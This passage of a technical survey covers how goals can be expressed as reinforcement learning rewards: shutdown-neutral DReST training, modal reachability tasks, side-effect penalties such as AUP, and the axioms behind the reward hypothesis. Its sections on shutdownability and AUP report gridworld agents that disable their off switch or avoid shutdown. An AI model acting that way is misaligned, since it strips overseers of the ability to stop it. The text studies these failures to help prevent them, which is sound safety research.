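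DReST gives the agent a reason to randomise only if the agent can't remember earlier episodes. If it could see the length of the previous episode, it would switch lengths each time and earn 2. Once the state includes the earlier episodes, DReST is Markovian and, like any Markovian reward, has a deterministic optimal policy. The designer therefore has to keep the record of the past from the agent, whereas in the coffee task the designer had to provide one. This could be difficult with a system that keeps notes between tasks.

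Thornley and colleagues first tested the reward on simple agents in gridworlds, and the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to deep reinforcement learning and language models, and tested the agents on tasks they had not seen in training. In an early online summary, agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, both scored 0.74 out of 1 for usefulness, and scored 0.75 and 0.77 respectively for neutrality. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the gridworld results as near-optimal, which seems generous for these held-out tasks.

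According to the summary as updated on 7 October 2026, the DReST agents were 11% (PPO) and 17% (A2C) more useful than agents trained with a more conventional reward, so neutrality didn't reduce usefulness in these tests. The conventionally trained agents may have been less useful because an agent that nearly always chooses the same length gets little practice at the others.

The early summary reported scores of 1.00 on both measures for two language models with about 8 billion parameters. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of these results. They repeated the experiments with four mostly larger models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b), shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. They report that the models still learned to be useful and neutral in unfamiliar contexts.

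Shuffling the options removes one source of error, but it can also make a model seem to choose randomly when it doesn't. A model that always picks the first option will choose each length about equally often across shuffled prompts. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to present the same options in the same order many times and see whether the model's choice varies.

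## Keeping the ability to go back

"You should always be able to return to the start" is a sensible instruction for a robot exploring a building. A robot that walks to the far end and stays there still obeys it, as long as the way back remains open. A Markovian reward scores the moves the robot makes, but this instruction is about whether the robot could return, even if it never does.

Skalse and Abate call such goals modal tasks, after the distinction in philosophy between what happens and what could happen. For example, "nothing can travel faster than light" is a stronger claim than "nothing travels faster than light". Linear temporal logic can't express modal tasks, because its formulas describe only what happens along a trajectory. Computation tree logic, a related language that describes branching futures, can express many of them.

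### Rewards that depend on the environment

A modal reward function takes the environment's transition function τ, the table of all its transition probabilities, as an extra input:

R◇(s, a, s′, τ).

For example, a reward function might give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent can't get back to the start. The transition function τ alone determines which states those are.

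Skalse and Abate prove that, in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as a given modal reward does. But unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does so in every environment.

If τ is fixed, the modal reward depends only on the transition, so it is an ordinary reward. This proves the first part. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous", which means that one ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether any particular task is vacuous, and we need an example for that.

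### A door that may lock

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with a door to a storeroom. At each step it can stay where it is or use the door. In one building the door swings both ways. In another it locks behind the robot, and trying it from inside does nothing. The robot earns 0.4 for each step that ends in the storeroom, where it has work to do, and −1 for each step that ends in a place from which it can't reach the hall. With γ = 0.9, its two main plans have these values:

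| Plan | Door swings both ways | Door locks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the storeroom and stay there | 4 | −6 |

No ordinary reward can rank the plans correctly in both buildings. A robot that enters the storeroom and stays never tries the door again, so it makes the same transitions whether or not the door has locked. Each plan therefore has the same occupancy measure in both buildings, and the same value under any ordinary reward. A penalty of 1 for every step in the storeroom ranks the plans correctly if the door locks, but needlessly keeps the robot from its work if it doesn't.

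Adding memory doesn't help, because the robot's whole history is also the same in both buildings. Rewarding actions solved the coin-flip example of Abel and colleagues, but it doesn't help here because the right action depends on the environment.

If the robot can see what kind of door it faces, the designer can record this in the state and treat the two buildings as one larger environment. An ordinary reward can then penalise the robot only when it enters through a door that locks. This works only for differences between buildings that the designer has thought to include.

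*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, presents modal tasks as one of three disproofs of Sutton's hypothesis. This disproof is the weakest of the three, because a modal reward still gives the agent a reward to maximise in every environment, even though it can't be the same function of the transition in all of them.

### Can the designer work out the reward?

A designer who knows the building can calculate the right ordinary reward, but Skalse and Abate argue in the first section of their paper that this is laborious and that reinforcement learning is meant for unknown environments.

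The first half of the reply overstates the work involved. In a known finite environment, a short program can search backwards from the start and find all the states that allow a return. The second half is stronger, but Skalse and Abate go too far when they add that a method that needs a model of the environment is arguably not reinforcement learning. Many standard algorithms learn a model and plan with it. A designer who runs the search has in effect written a modal reward and used a program to turn it into an ordinary one. The designer has to run the program again for every new building and needs a correct map of each one.

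Modal tasks can also be useful when the designer has a model of the environment but doesn't fully trust it. A robot that trains in a simulator could learn to avoid unsafe states, or to avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one. Skalse and Abate suggest that the second task leaves a margin of safety in case the risk is higher in reality than in the simulator.

### Letting the agent learn what it could do

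The agent could instead learn what is possible and calculate the modal reward itself. Skalse and Abate outline a method in which the agent learns several value functions at once. One is for the modal task, and each of the others measures how well the agent could do something else from its current state, such as return to the start. Q-learning works here because it can estimate the value of one policy while the agent follows another, so the robot doesn't have to go back each time to learn that it could.

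For example, one side task is meant to keep the agent away from danger. It gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state and has a discount of 0.7. The value of this side task is subtracted from the agent's ordinary reward. If the agent could reach an unsafe state with certainty in one move, it loses 1 from its reward. If it would need four moves, it loses about 0.34, and with ten moves it loses about 0.04.

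One proposal for making an agent keep the ability to go back is to multiply the ordinary reward by a number that is close to 1 when the agent can easily return and 0 when it can't. But if a robot receives a reward of -1 at every step, locking itself in multiplies that penalty by 0, so the robot has a reason to do it. The formula is safe only if the ordinary reward is never negative.

Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge to the best policy in small environments, but they haven't implemented it. They also worry that the agent will explore mainly where it gets reward and learn too little about how to go back.

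These errors can go in either direction. If the robot counts a route as closed until it has used it, it treats a swinging door like a locked one and is too cautious. To find out that a door locks, it may have to lock itself in, which is harmless in a simulator that resets but not in a real building.

A learned model can also predict routes that don't exist. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) found in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* that planning agents' models propose target states the agents can't reach, which leads to delusional behaviour. They reduced the problem by training a separate evaluator to reject such targets. For a modal reward, predicting a way back that doesn't exist is the more dangerous error, because it makes an irreversible action look safe. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will also tend to favour actions whose value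 the model has overestimated.

### Relative reachability

Researchers had studied particular modal tasks before anyone used the name. They wanted to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room, without having to list them all in advance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalising an agent when it can no longer reach states that it could otherwise have reached.

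The reachability of state y from state x is

reach(x, y) = the maximum over policies of E[δᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and δ is a discount of at most 1. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

d(s, b) = (1/number of states) · Σ_y max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

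The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β · d, where the designer chooses the weight β.

In the door example with δ = 0.9, a robot that does nothing stays in the hall, where the hall's reachability is 1 and the storeroom's is 0.9. If the robot enters the storeroom, the storeroom's reachability rises to 1, and the hall's falls to 0.9 if the door swings or to 0 if it locks. The penalty for entering is therefore 0.1/2 = 0.05 if the door swings and 1/2 = 0.5 if it locks.

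One of the experiments used a small grid in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side. Agents with no penalty took the shortest path, as did agents with a penalty for making the baseline state unreachable. That penalty is at its maximum on both paths, because the agent can't restore the exact original arrangement after either push. It can't get the box out of the corner, and if it undoes the sideways push, it ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

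The opening instruction would fail in the same way if "the start" included the position of the box. It would also forbid a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough reward can outweigh it, but the designer has to choose the right weight. Krakovna and colleagues chose β for each penalty by testing which value did best on the designer's true objective, which is hard to do before deploying a new system.

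The choice of baseline causes further problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may interfere with changes it didn't cause. In a test with a conveyor belt, agents took a dish of sushi off the belt to stop a person from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent's actions, the agent may undo its own work. Agents earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back on the belt because the vase breaks in the baseline.

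*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The penalty then depends only on the latest transition and τ, so it fits the definition of a modal reward exactly. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Since a crash would also spill the coffee in the car, the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

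### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also replaced reachability with the ability to earn other rewards. The designer supplies auxiliary rewards R₁, …, Rₙ, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return that the agent could get under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent

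R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

In the door example, let one auxiliary reward pay 1 for each step that ends in the hall and another pay 1 for each step that ends in the storeroom. The robot in the hall then has these attainable returns:

| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Enter, door swings | Enter, door locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Storeroom | 9 | 10 | 10 |

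The changes add up to 2 if the door swings and 11 if it locks. Dividing by 19 gives 0.11 and 0.58. The penalty applies only once, because staying in the storeroom is the same as doing nothing. If the penalty replaces the −1 and λ = 10, entering is worth 4 − 1.05 = 2.95 if the door swings and 4 − 5.79 = −1.79 if it locks. The same formula now gives the right choice in both buildings. But if the reward for the work were ten times as large, a robot with the same λ would lock itself in.

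AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to keep the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the off switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also get in the way of changes the designer wants.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP with random auxiliary rewards in five gridworlds. To pass, the agent had to avoid one behavior in each: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet. AUP passed all five tests, while relative reachability failed the off switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the baseline relative reachability uses and to the fact that it ignores gains in reachability. They expect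 it would pass if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains.

A simpler version of AUP, without a model of the environment, disabled the off switch. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that the agent stays on, and the discount is 0.996, as in the tests. The agent can get a return of 250 if it disables the switch immediately, or 249 if it does nothing for one step and then disables it, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. The full version avoids this mistake by simulating nine steps ahead, during which an agent that does nothing is switched off.

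The full version had a perfect model for these simulations. The results therefore support the penalty, but they provide little evidence about unknown environments, which are the main reason for using a modal reward.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that AUP protects the agent's own options rather than other people's. A robot that locks a person in a room and keeps the key may lose very little of its own ability, so AUP may barely penalize it.

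Both penalties were also hard to scale. Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced large test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, said that both methods needed more research before they could work there. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks, using a single random auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. This method removes the incentive to interfere with other people's actions, but the paper leaves extending it to environments with randomness for later work.

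### Uncertain agents and software tools

An agent often doesn't know exactly what state it is in. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to this case by averaging over the agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot thinks the storeroom door is equally likely to swing or lock, and the only auxiliary measure is 1 when the robot can reach the hall and 0 when it can't. Entering lowers the expected measure from 1 to 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5.

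Nayebi ranks this penalty fourth of five priorities, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above the task itself. For a single decision, the probability of breaking a safety rule is at most a constant times the errors in the learned utilities and in planning. The constant is large if the priorities' weights are close together, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

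*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight of an AUP-like penalty during use, raising it after each bad outcome. The increase may come too late if the outcome is irreversible.

Other recent work studies language-model agents that use software tools. *POLAR* (2026) calculates a reversibility score for each action from a formal description of the tools and their effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proves that better planning can't remove the loss from an incompatible action that the agent has already taken and can't exactly undo. To reduce that loss, developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel an order.

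In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) take the designer's approach of labeling tools in advance. Their registry sorts 536 tools into five classes, from tools that only read data to tools whose effects can't be undone, such as disclosing information to outsiders. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry.

Their tests also show why a fixed label can be wrong. The registry lists saving a change in Git, a version-control program, as reversible, but the documented undo command didn't restore everything when a merge of two versions was pending. In another test, restoring a saved copy of a file recovered the original text but erased edits that someone else had made since.

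## Which assumption each task breaks

A Markovian reward can't make a robot fetch coffee before going to the office, and it can't make an even mix of two actions the only optimal policy. Adding memory fixes the first problem but not the second, because the two goals break different assumptions about preferences. Bowling and colleagues state these assumptions as five axioms. They prove that a preference satisfies all five exactly when a Markovian reward can express it, provided the discount may depend on the transition.

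### The five axioms

The theorem concerns preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, and over lotteries that produce such histories. Write A ≽ B if A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B if they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives a history from A with probability p and one from B otherwise. Four of the axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
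- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p.

A preference satisfies these four exactly when it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility u(h) of the history h. We can set the utility of the empty history to 0.

The four axioms alone already yield a reward. If the agent has history h and then makes transition t, the designer can pay it

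r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is h followed by t. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, because everything else cancels. If rewards may depend on the entire past, the reward hypothesis is therefore true of every preference that satisfies the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues call this case trivial and note that a bounded agent or designer may be unable to compute such a reward.

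The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward Markovian. Let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and a history from A follows. For every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A,

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to read in terms of utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

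Putting t in front of two futures multiplies the difference between their values by γ(t). The axiom uses lotteries only because preferences don't include numbers to subtract. If γ(t) = 1, the axiom means that it doesn't matter which of two equally likely futures t delays.

The theorem now takes one more step. Let B be the empty history, replace A with a single history h, and write r(t) for u(t). Then

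u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This is the ordinary return with a transition-dependent discount. We can find the discount for a transition t by comparing the value of doing t once with the value of doing it twice. If once is worth 2 and twice is worth 3.8, then 3.8 = 2 + 2γ(t), so γ(t) = 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that makes this comparison for each transition. The algorithm assumes that the axioms hold, and repeating a transition worth 0 doesn't determine its discount.

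### How much may the past matter?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already added three conditions to the four axioms, each stronger than the one before. Memorylessness requires that the ranking of futures not depend on the past. Additivity requires that the past add the same amount to the utility of every future. They state this formally as a condition on lotteries, which they admit is hard to interpret. Path-obliviousness requires that only the first and last states matter. They suggest that chess and tennis fit this condition, but that gymnastics and diving don't, because the judges score the whole performance.

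| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| None | Any function of the whole history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state), for some function φ |

Bowling and colleagues present a proof that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if γ(t) can be any number from 0 upwards, but strictly, the equivalence fails at 0. A discount of 0 makes the agent indifferent between all futures, which is useful for ending an episode, but under memorylessness, a past event can't erase a preference.

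Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a designer can get the same effect as discounting by ending each run at random. With γ = 0.9, the run would end with probability 0.1 after each step. Whether discounting breaks additivity therefore depends on whether the designer treats it as part of the goal or part of the environment.

### Sorting the seven kinds of goal

The table sorts the goals from the earlier sections by the assumption they break. Several of the seven kinds of goal appear more than once because different versions can break different assumptions.

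| Assumption broken | Goal | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal γ-indifference | Always move in the same direction | Store the first move in the state |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Maximise the expected square root of the return | Store the earnings so far |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Fetch coffee, then go to the office | Add a reward machine |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Add two goals with different discount factors | Store a current weight for each goal |
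| Temporal γ-indifference | Explore evenly within each run | Store the history |
| Continuity | Give one reward strict priority | Compare a list of rewards in order |
| Independence | Maximise the lowest of several values | Change the reward during training |
| Independence | Explore or mix actions evenly on average | Change the reward during training, or penalise the policy directly |
| Independence | Maximise the average of the worst runs (CVaR) | Store the earnings and search for a threshold |
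| Independence and continuity | Maximise one reward above a floor on another | Keep the rewards separate |
| Goals rank finite histories | Visit A again and again | Use an average reward with a reward machine |
| Goals don't mention the environment | Stay able to return to the start | Give the reward function the transition probabilities |
| Only the constant discount below 1 | Eventually reach the base | Let the discount depend on the transition |

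### Goals that memory can fix

The five goals that break only temporal γ-indifference assign a utility to each history, so they satisfy the first four axioms. They break the fifth because an earlier event changes which future is better.

In the coffee task, going to the office and staying in the hall both have a utility of 0 if the robot never gets coffee, but going to the office is better once it has coffee. The axiom could hold only if multiplying a difference of 0 by γ(t) gave a positive number. With the square-root utility, earning 10 first reverses the choice between the certain 4 and the gamble. With two discount factors, a delay of one step reverses the choice between x and y. An agent that has to explore evenly within a run should prefer b after a, and a after b.

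The "exclusive or" task is similar. After action 1 in the first state, action 2 is better in the second state, so the axiom requires action 2 to be better on its own. After action 2 in the first state, action 1 is better in the second, so the axiom also requires action 1 to be better on its own. Bowling and colleagues mention only the first comparison, but the contradiction needs both.

These goals satisfy the first four axioms, so the history-dependent reward r(t; h) exists for each of them. Each repair in the table stores the part of the history that this reward depends on.

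*Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) makes a related criticism of economic models that add up the utilities of separate stages. With a square-root utility, winning 4 twice has a utility of √8, or about 2.83, but adding the two utilities gives 4. The sum is right only if utility is linear in money.

### Goals that memory can't fix

A reward function ranks lotteries by expected value no matter how much memory it uses, and any such ranking satisfies independence and continuity. If a goal violates either axiom for behaviours the agent can choose between, no reward function on a larger state can fully express it.

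Independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options cannot be better than both. In the two-action environment, "always a" and "always b" score the same on entropy and on the smaller of p and 1 − p, but an even mixture scores higher on both measures. Objectives that use a KL penalty or the probability of at least one success in several tries can also rank a mixture above both of its parts.

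CVaR also breaks independence. In the earlier coin-toss example, the toss mixed each option equally with a certain 3. Planning to gamble was better before the toss, but the certain 1 was better after tails. Searching for a threshold works around the violation because each threshold gives an expected-utility problem.

Sources disagree about which axiom risk-sensitive objectives violate. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. To maximize the mean minus three times the variance of the total, the agent should always choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend a larger state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) write in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the independence axiom excludes risk-sensitive objectives.

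Each account fits some kinds of caution. A square-root utility is cautious and satisfies independence, but a variance penalty violates it. With a penalty of three times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than the certain 0. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the best policy can be identified with an ordinary reward if the state stores the first reward. A variance penalty can't be written as an expected utility, however much the state stores.

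A floor breaks independence, as an earlier section showed, and it also breaks continuity. Suppose J₁ = p must be at least 0.5 and J₂ = 1 − p. The even mix is best, "always a" is worse but meets the floor, and "always b" misses it. Any mixture of the even mix with "always b" also misses the floor, however small the share of "always b", so no mixture is exactly as good as "always a". (Bowling and colleagues' own example for continuity doesn't work, because it treats a history as breaking the constraint when their example for independence needs it to have room to spare.)

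Strict priority breaks only continuity, so it remains close to ordinary reward maximisation.

A designer can sometimes replace one of these goals with another that has the same effect. Putting a random number in the prompt, as in the earlier example, works because "say heads if the number is below 0.5" is a condition that can be checked on each history separately.

### Goals outside the theorem

Modal tasks break none of the axioms, because they aren't preferences over histories. In the door example, the robot's history is the same in both buildings, but the designer judges it differently in each.

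However, Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe more than the agent does. If the designer sees what kind of door each building has, the designer's histories include it, which amounts to the earlier repair of recording it in the state.

Goals about infinite runs, such as visiting A infinitely often, are also a poor fit. Any finite history can be followed by endless visits to A or by none, so it doesn't determine whether the robot will keep returning. A designer could instead use a condition such as "the robot visited A in the second half of the run so far". For stationary policies in a finite environment, the probability of this condition approaches the probability of endless visits as the run gets longer. But whether an earlier visit counts depends on the length of the run, so the condition breaks temporal γ-indifference.

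"Eventually reach the base" breaks only the assumption of a constant discount. The reward is 1 for arriving, and the discount is 1 on the way and 0 on arrival. A history's utility is then 1 if the rover has arrived and 0 if it hasn't, so a late arrival counts as much as an early one. The exponential utility and the cliff example with two rates of delay also satisfy all five axioms if the discount can depend on the transition.

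For policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues prefer π₁ to π₂ if, from some step onwards, the history so far is at least as good under π₁. This rule covers average rewards as well as discounted ones. Without discounting, a policy that earns 0.02 per step draws level after 500 steps with one that earns 5 at the start and 0.01 per step, and then stays ahead.

The rule doesn't rank two policies if one's totals run 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the other's run 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because neither stays ahead. Preferences over policies can therefore be incomplete even when preferences over histories are complete. The rule also breaks some ties in the usual policy value. With γ = 0.9, earning 10 immediately and earning 1 per step forever both have a value of 10, but the rule ranks the first higher because the second's total stays below 10 after any finite number of steps. Abel and Ho describe the rule as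 natural but "just one choice", and Bowling and colleagues cite alternatives by Matthew Sobel and Silviu Pitis.

### Are completeness and independence demands of reason?

Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas* questions this with examples from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. This is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between two careers should choose one if its salary rises slightly, but many people struggling to choose between careers would remain undecided.

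A designer who leaves some pairs uncompared can still use a reward. The linear programs in the earlier sections find one that meets the stated demands, but this reward also ranks the other pairs, so the designer cannot use it to tell the agent that a comparison was left open on purpose.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues that completeness fails for the final goal of living things, which is to survive and reproduce. Its example is that grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches and neither is better than the other, but this concerns how we rank species, not what any organism prefers. The paper also argues that survival can't give a complete ranking because it is a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. But a minimum does give a complete ranking, because every outcome falls into one of two ranks,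 "survives" or "doesn't survive".

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify independence with a coin toss. Suppose someone has tossed a coin but not shown you the result. If it landed heads, you get N whatever you choose. If it landed tails, you get your choice of L or M. Your choice matters only after tails, so you should choose whichever of L and M you prefer.

Many people violate independence in the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both of the first options gives the second pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence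 that people can pursue rational goals in irrational ways.

They also propose a weaker condition, sequential consistency, which they find much harder to reject. It requires that once part of a history has happened, the best way to continue doesn't depend on pasts that didn't happen. Constraints on averages violate this condition too. In Szepesvári's example with two starting states, an agent that starts on the left is allowed to move right sometimes, but only because other runs start on the right. If we apply the same constraint to a run known to have started on the left, the agent must always stay.

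This is a good objection if the agent acts only once. It is weaker for a company that runs a thousand delivery robots under a limit on total accidents, because other robots actually start from the other positions.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals' everyday goals also break independence, since a forager may seek food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. A budget on average risk does break independence. But a lethal body temperature limits each individual life, and a utility function can represent that limit by giving every fatal history a low value, which satisfies independence.

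### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is about goals, whereas *Reward is enough* (David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, 2021) claims that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim could be true even if some goals can't be expressed as rewards, since an agent might become intelligent by pursuing one that can. And even if every goal could be expressed as a reward, that wouldn't show that maximising reward produces intelligence.

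In reply, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. They quote Silver and colleagues' claim that such a reward can represent weighted sums of several goals, different trade-offs between the present and the future, and a preference for or against risk. It can always represent weighted sums if the goals share a discount. The time trade-offs and risk preferences can break the fifth axiom but satisfy the first four, so a single-number reward can represent them if it can depend on the past. The list doesn't include strict priorities or floors, which a single-number reward can't represent even with memory.

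Vamplew and colleagues give strict priority as one of their examples. They also argue that weighted sums can't find certain compromises. Suppose three options are worth (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two goals. With any positive weights, one of the outer options scores higher than the middle one. But an agent that may randomise can choose each outer option half the time and average 0.5 on both goals, which is better than the compromise. The argument therefore depends on assuming that the agent can't randomise.

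Their biological argument is less convincing. They conclude that one reward signal can't combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single reward can depend on how hungry the animal is, and handling the different delays requires only memory. Hamidi and Deacon, who share their doubts about scalar reward, concede that the state can include weights that change with context.

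Silver and colleagues argue that maximising a single reward is the general problem, and that problems with several objectives are special cases of it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so lists are more general. They are right about the format, but an agent can't decide what to do from a list of rewards until someone adds a rule for combining them. They also make the more practical argument that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when the designer's priorities change.

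*The Reward Hypothesis is False* claims to disprove the hypothesis using goals with several objectives, risk-averse goals and modal goals. It proves that no scalar, Markovian reward expresses them, but Sutton's statement of the hypothesis doesn't include the word "Markovian". If the reward can depend on history, a risk-averse utility of the return is no longer a counterexample. The argument from several objectives still holds, because history-dependent rewards can't express floors or strict priorities either.

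Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than calling it true or false. *Three Dogmas* accepts their conditions and recommends that researchers check what they give up when they write a reward function and stay open to other ways of stating goals.

### Disagreements about words

Some of this dispute is about what counts as the state. Skalse and Abate ask what a reward can express using the environment's given states, while Bowling and colleagues let the designer's observations include a finite automaton that tracks the task. Both are right about the coffee robot, because a Markovian reward can express its goal only if the state includes memory as well as location. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the choice of state explicit by defining preferences relative to a chosen system of states.

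Papers also differ in what they count as a reward. When the designer and the agent are separate, Bowling and colleagues let the designer send rewards that are already discounted. With γ = 0.9, the same event earns 1 at the first step and 0.81 at the third, so the reward depends on the time as well as the transition. Zahavy and colleagues go further and let the reward change throughout training, so they can call reward "enough" for goals that break independence.

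People also mean different things by "goal". If a goal is a single deterministic stationary policy, the hypothesis is true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also point out. If a goal is a preference over histories, whether the hypothesis is true depends on whether the preference satisfies the axioms. If a goal can also depend on what the agent could have done, the theorem doesn't cover some goals.

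Abel and Ho compare rewards to syntax, which helps to separate these questions because different rewards can have the same meaning. In one of their examples, a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and also rewards herself for each day's improvement. If she penalises herself equally for getting slower, the extra rewards leave her long-term goal unchanged. Without that penalty, she would earn the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again.

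They also list about a dozen ways of stating goals and mark many of them, including average reward, as more expressive than Markovian reward. That label is too simple for average reward. If two policies behave the same after the first step and only one collects a bonus on that step, discounted reward can rank one above the other, but long-run average reward always ranks them equally.

A designer who wants an even mix, or a limit on the average number of accidents, can accept every definition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem and still reject the independence axiom.

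## Choosing a way to state the objective, and learning it from people

A designer whose goal doesn't fit a Markovian reward has many other ways to state it. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 of them, which they call formalisms. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking of stationary policies that Y can. A single ranking that Y can produce and X can't, in one environment, is therefore enough to show that X can't replace Y. Subramani and colleagues determine whether the first formalism is at least as expressive as the second for all 17² = 289 ordered pairs.

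### What the comparison found

Four of the formalisms rank policies by averaging a score over trajectories: Markovian rewards, reward machines, linear temporal logic (LTL) and limit-average rewards. A designer who can assign any score to each trajectory can reproduce any policy ranking that these four can express.

This freedom lets the designer express nothing more than a single Markovian reward can when an arbitrary function f is applied to its return G before averaging, as the square root was in the section on gambles. This is because the designer can choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return. In the two-action environment, let γ = 0.1, R(a) = 1 and R(b) = 0. The trajectory a, b, a, a, … then has the return 1.011…, where each digit corresponds to one action. No other trajectory has this return, so f can assign any score to it. This requires unlimited precision. A computer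 that stores about 16 digits can't distinguish trajectories that first differ after step 20.

Scores for trajectories can't express every goal, because some goals depend on averages over many runs. "Outer nonlinear" rewards rank policies by f(J), where f is a function applied to the expected return J. In the two-action environment with γ = 0.9, R(a) = 1 and R(b) = 0, a policy that always chooses a with probability p has J = 10p. If f(J) = −(J − 5)², the only optimum is p = 0.5, an even mix of the two actions.

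The function f can depend on the whole occupancy measure, but the designer then needs one reward per possible transition, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. Ten states and three actions could require 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 rewards. Functions of this kind can reproduce every ranking that comes from scoring trajectories, from outer nonlinear rewards or from regularised reinforcement learning, which subtracts a term for the agent's action probabilities. They still can't express some strict priorities, because no single number can represent certain lexicographic rankings.

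### Why a reward machine can't replace temporal logic

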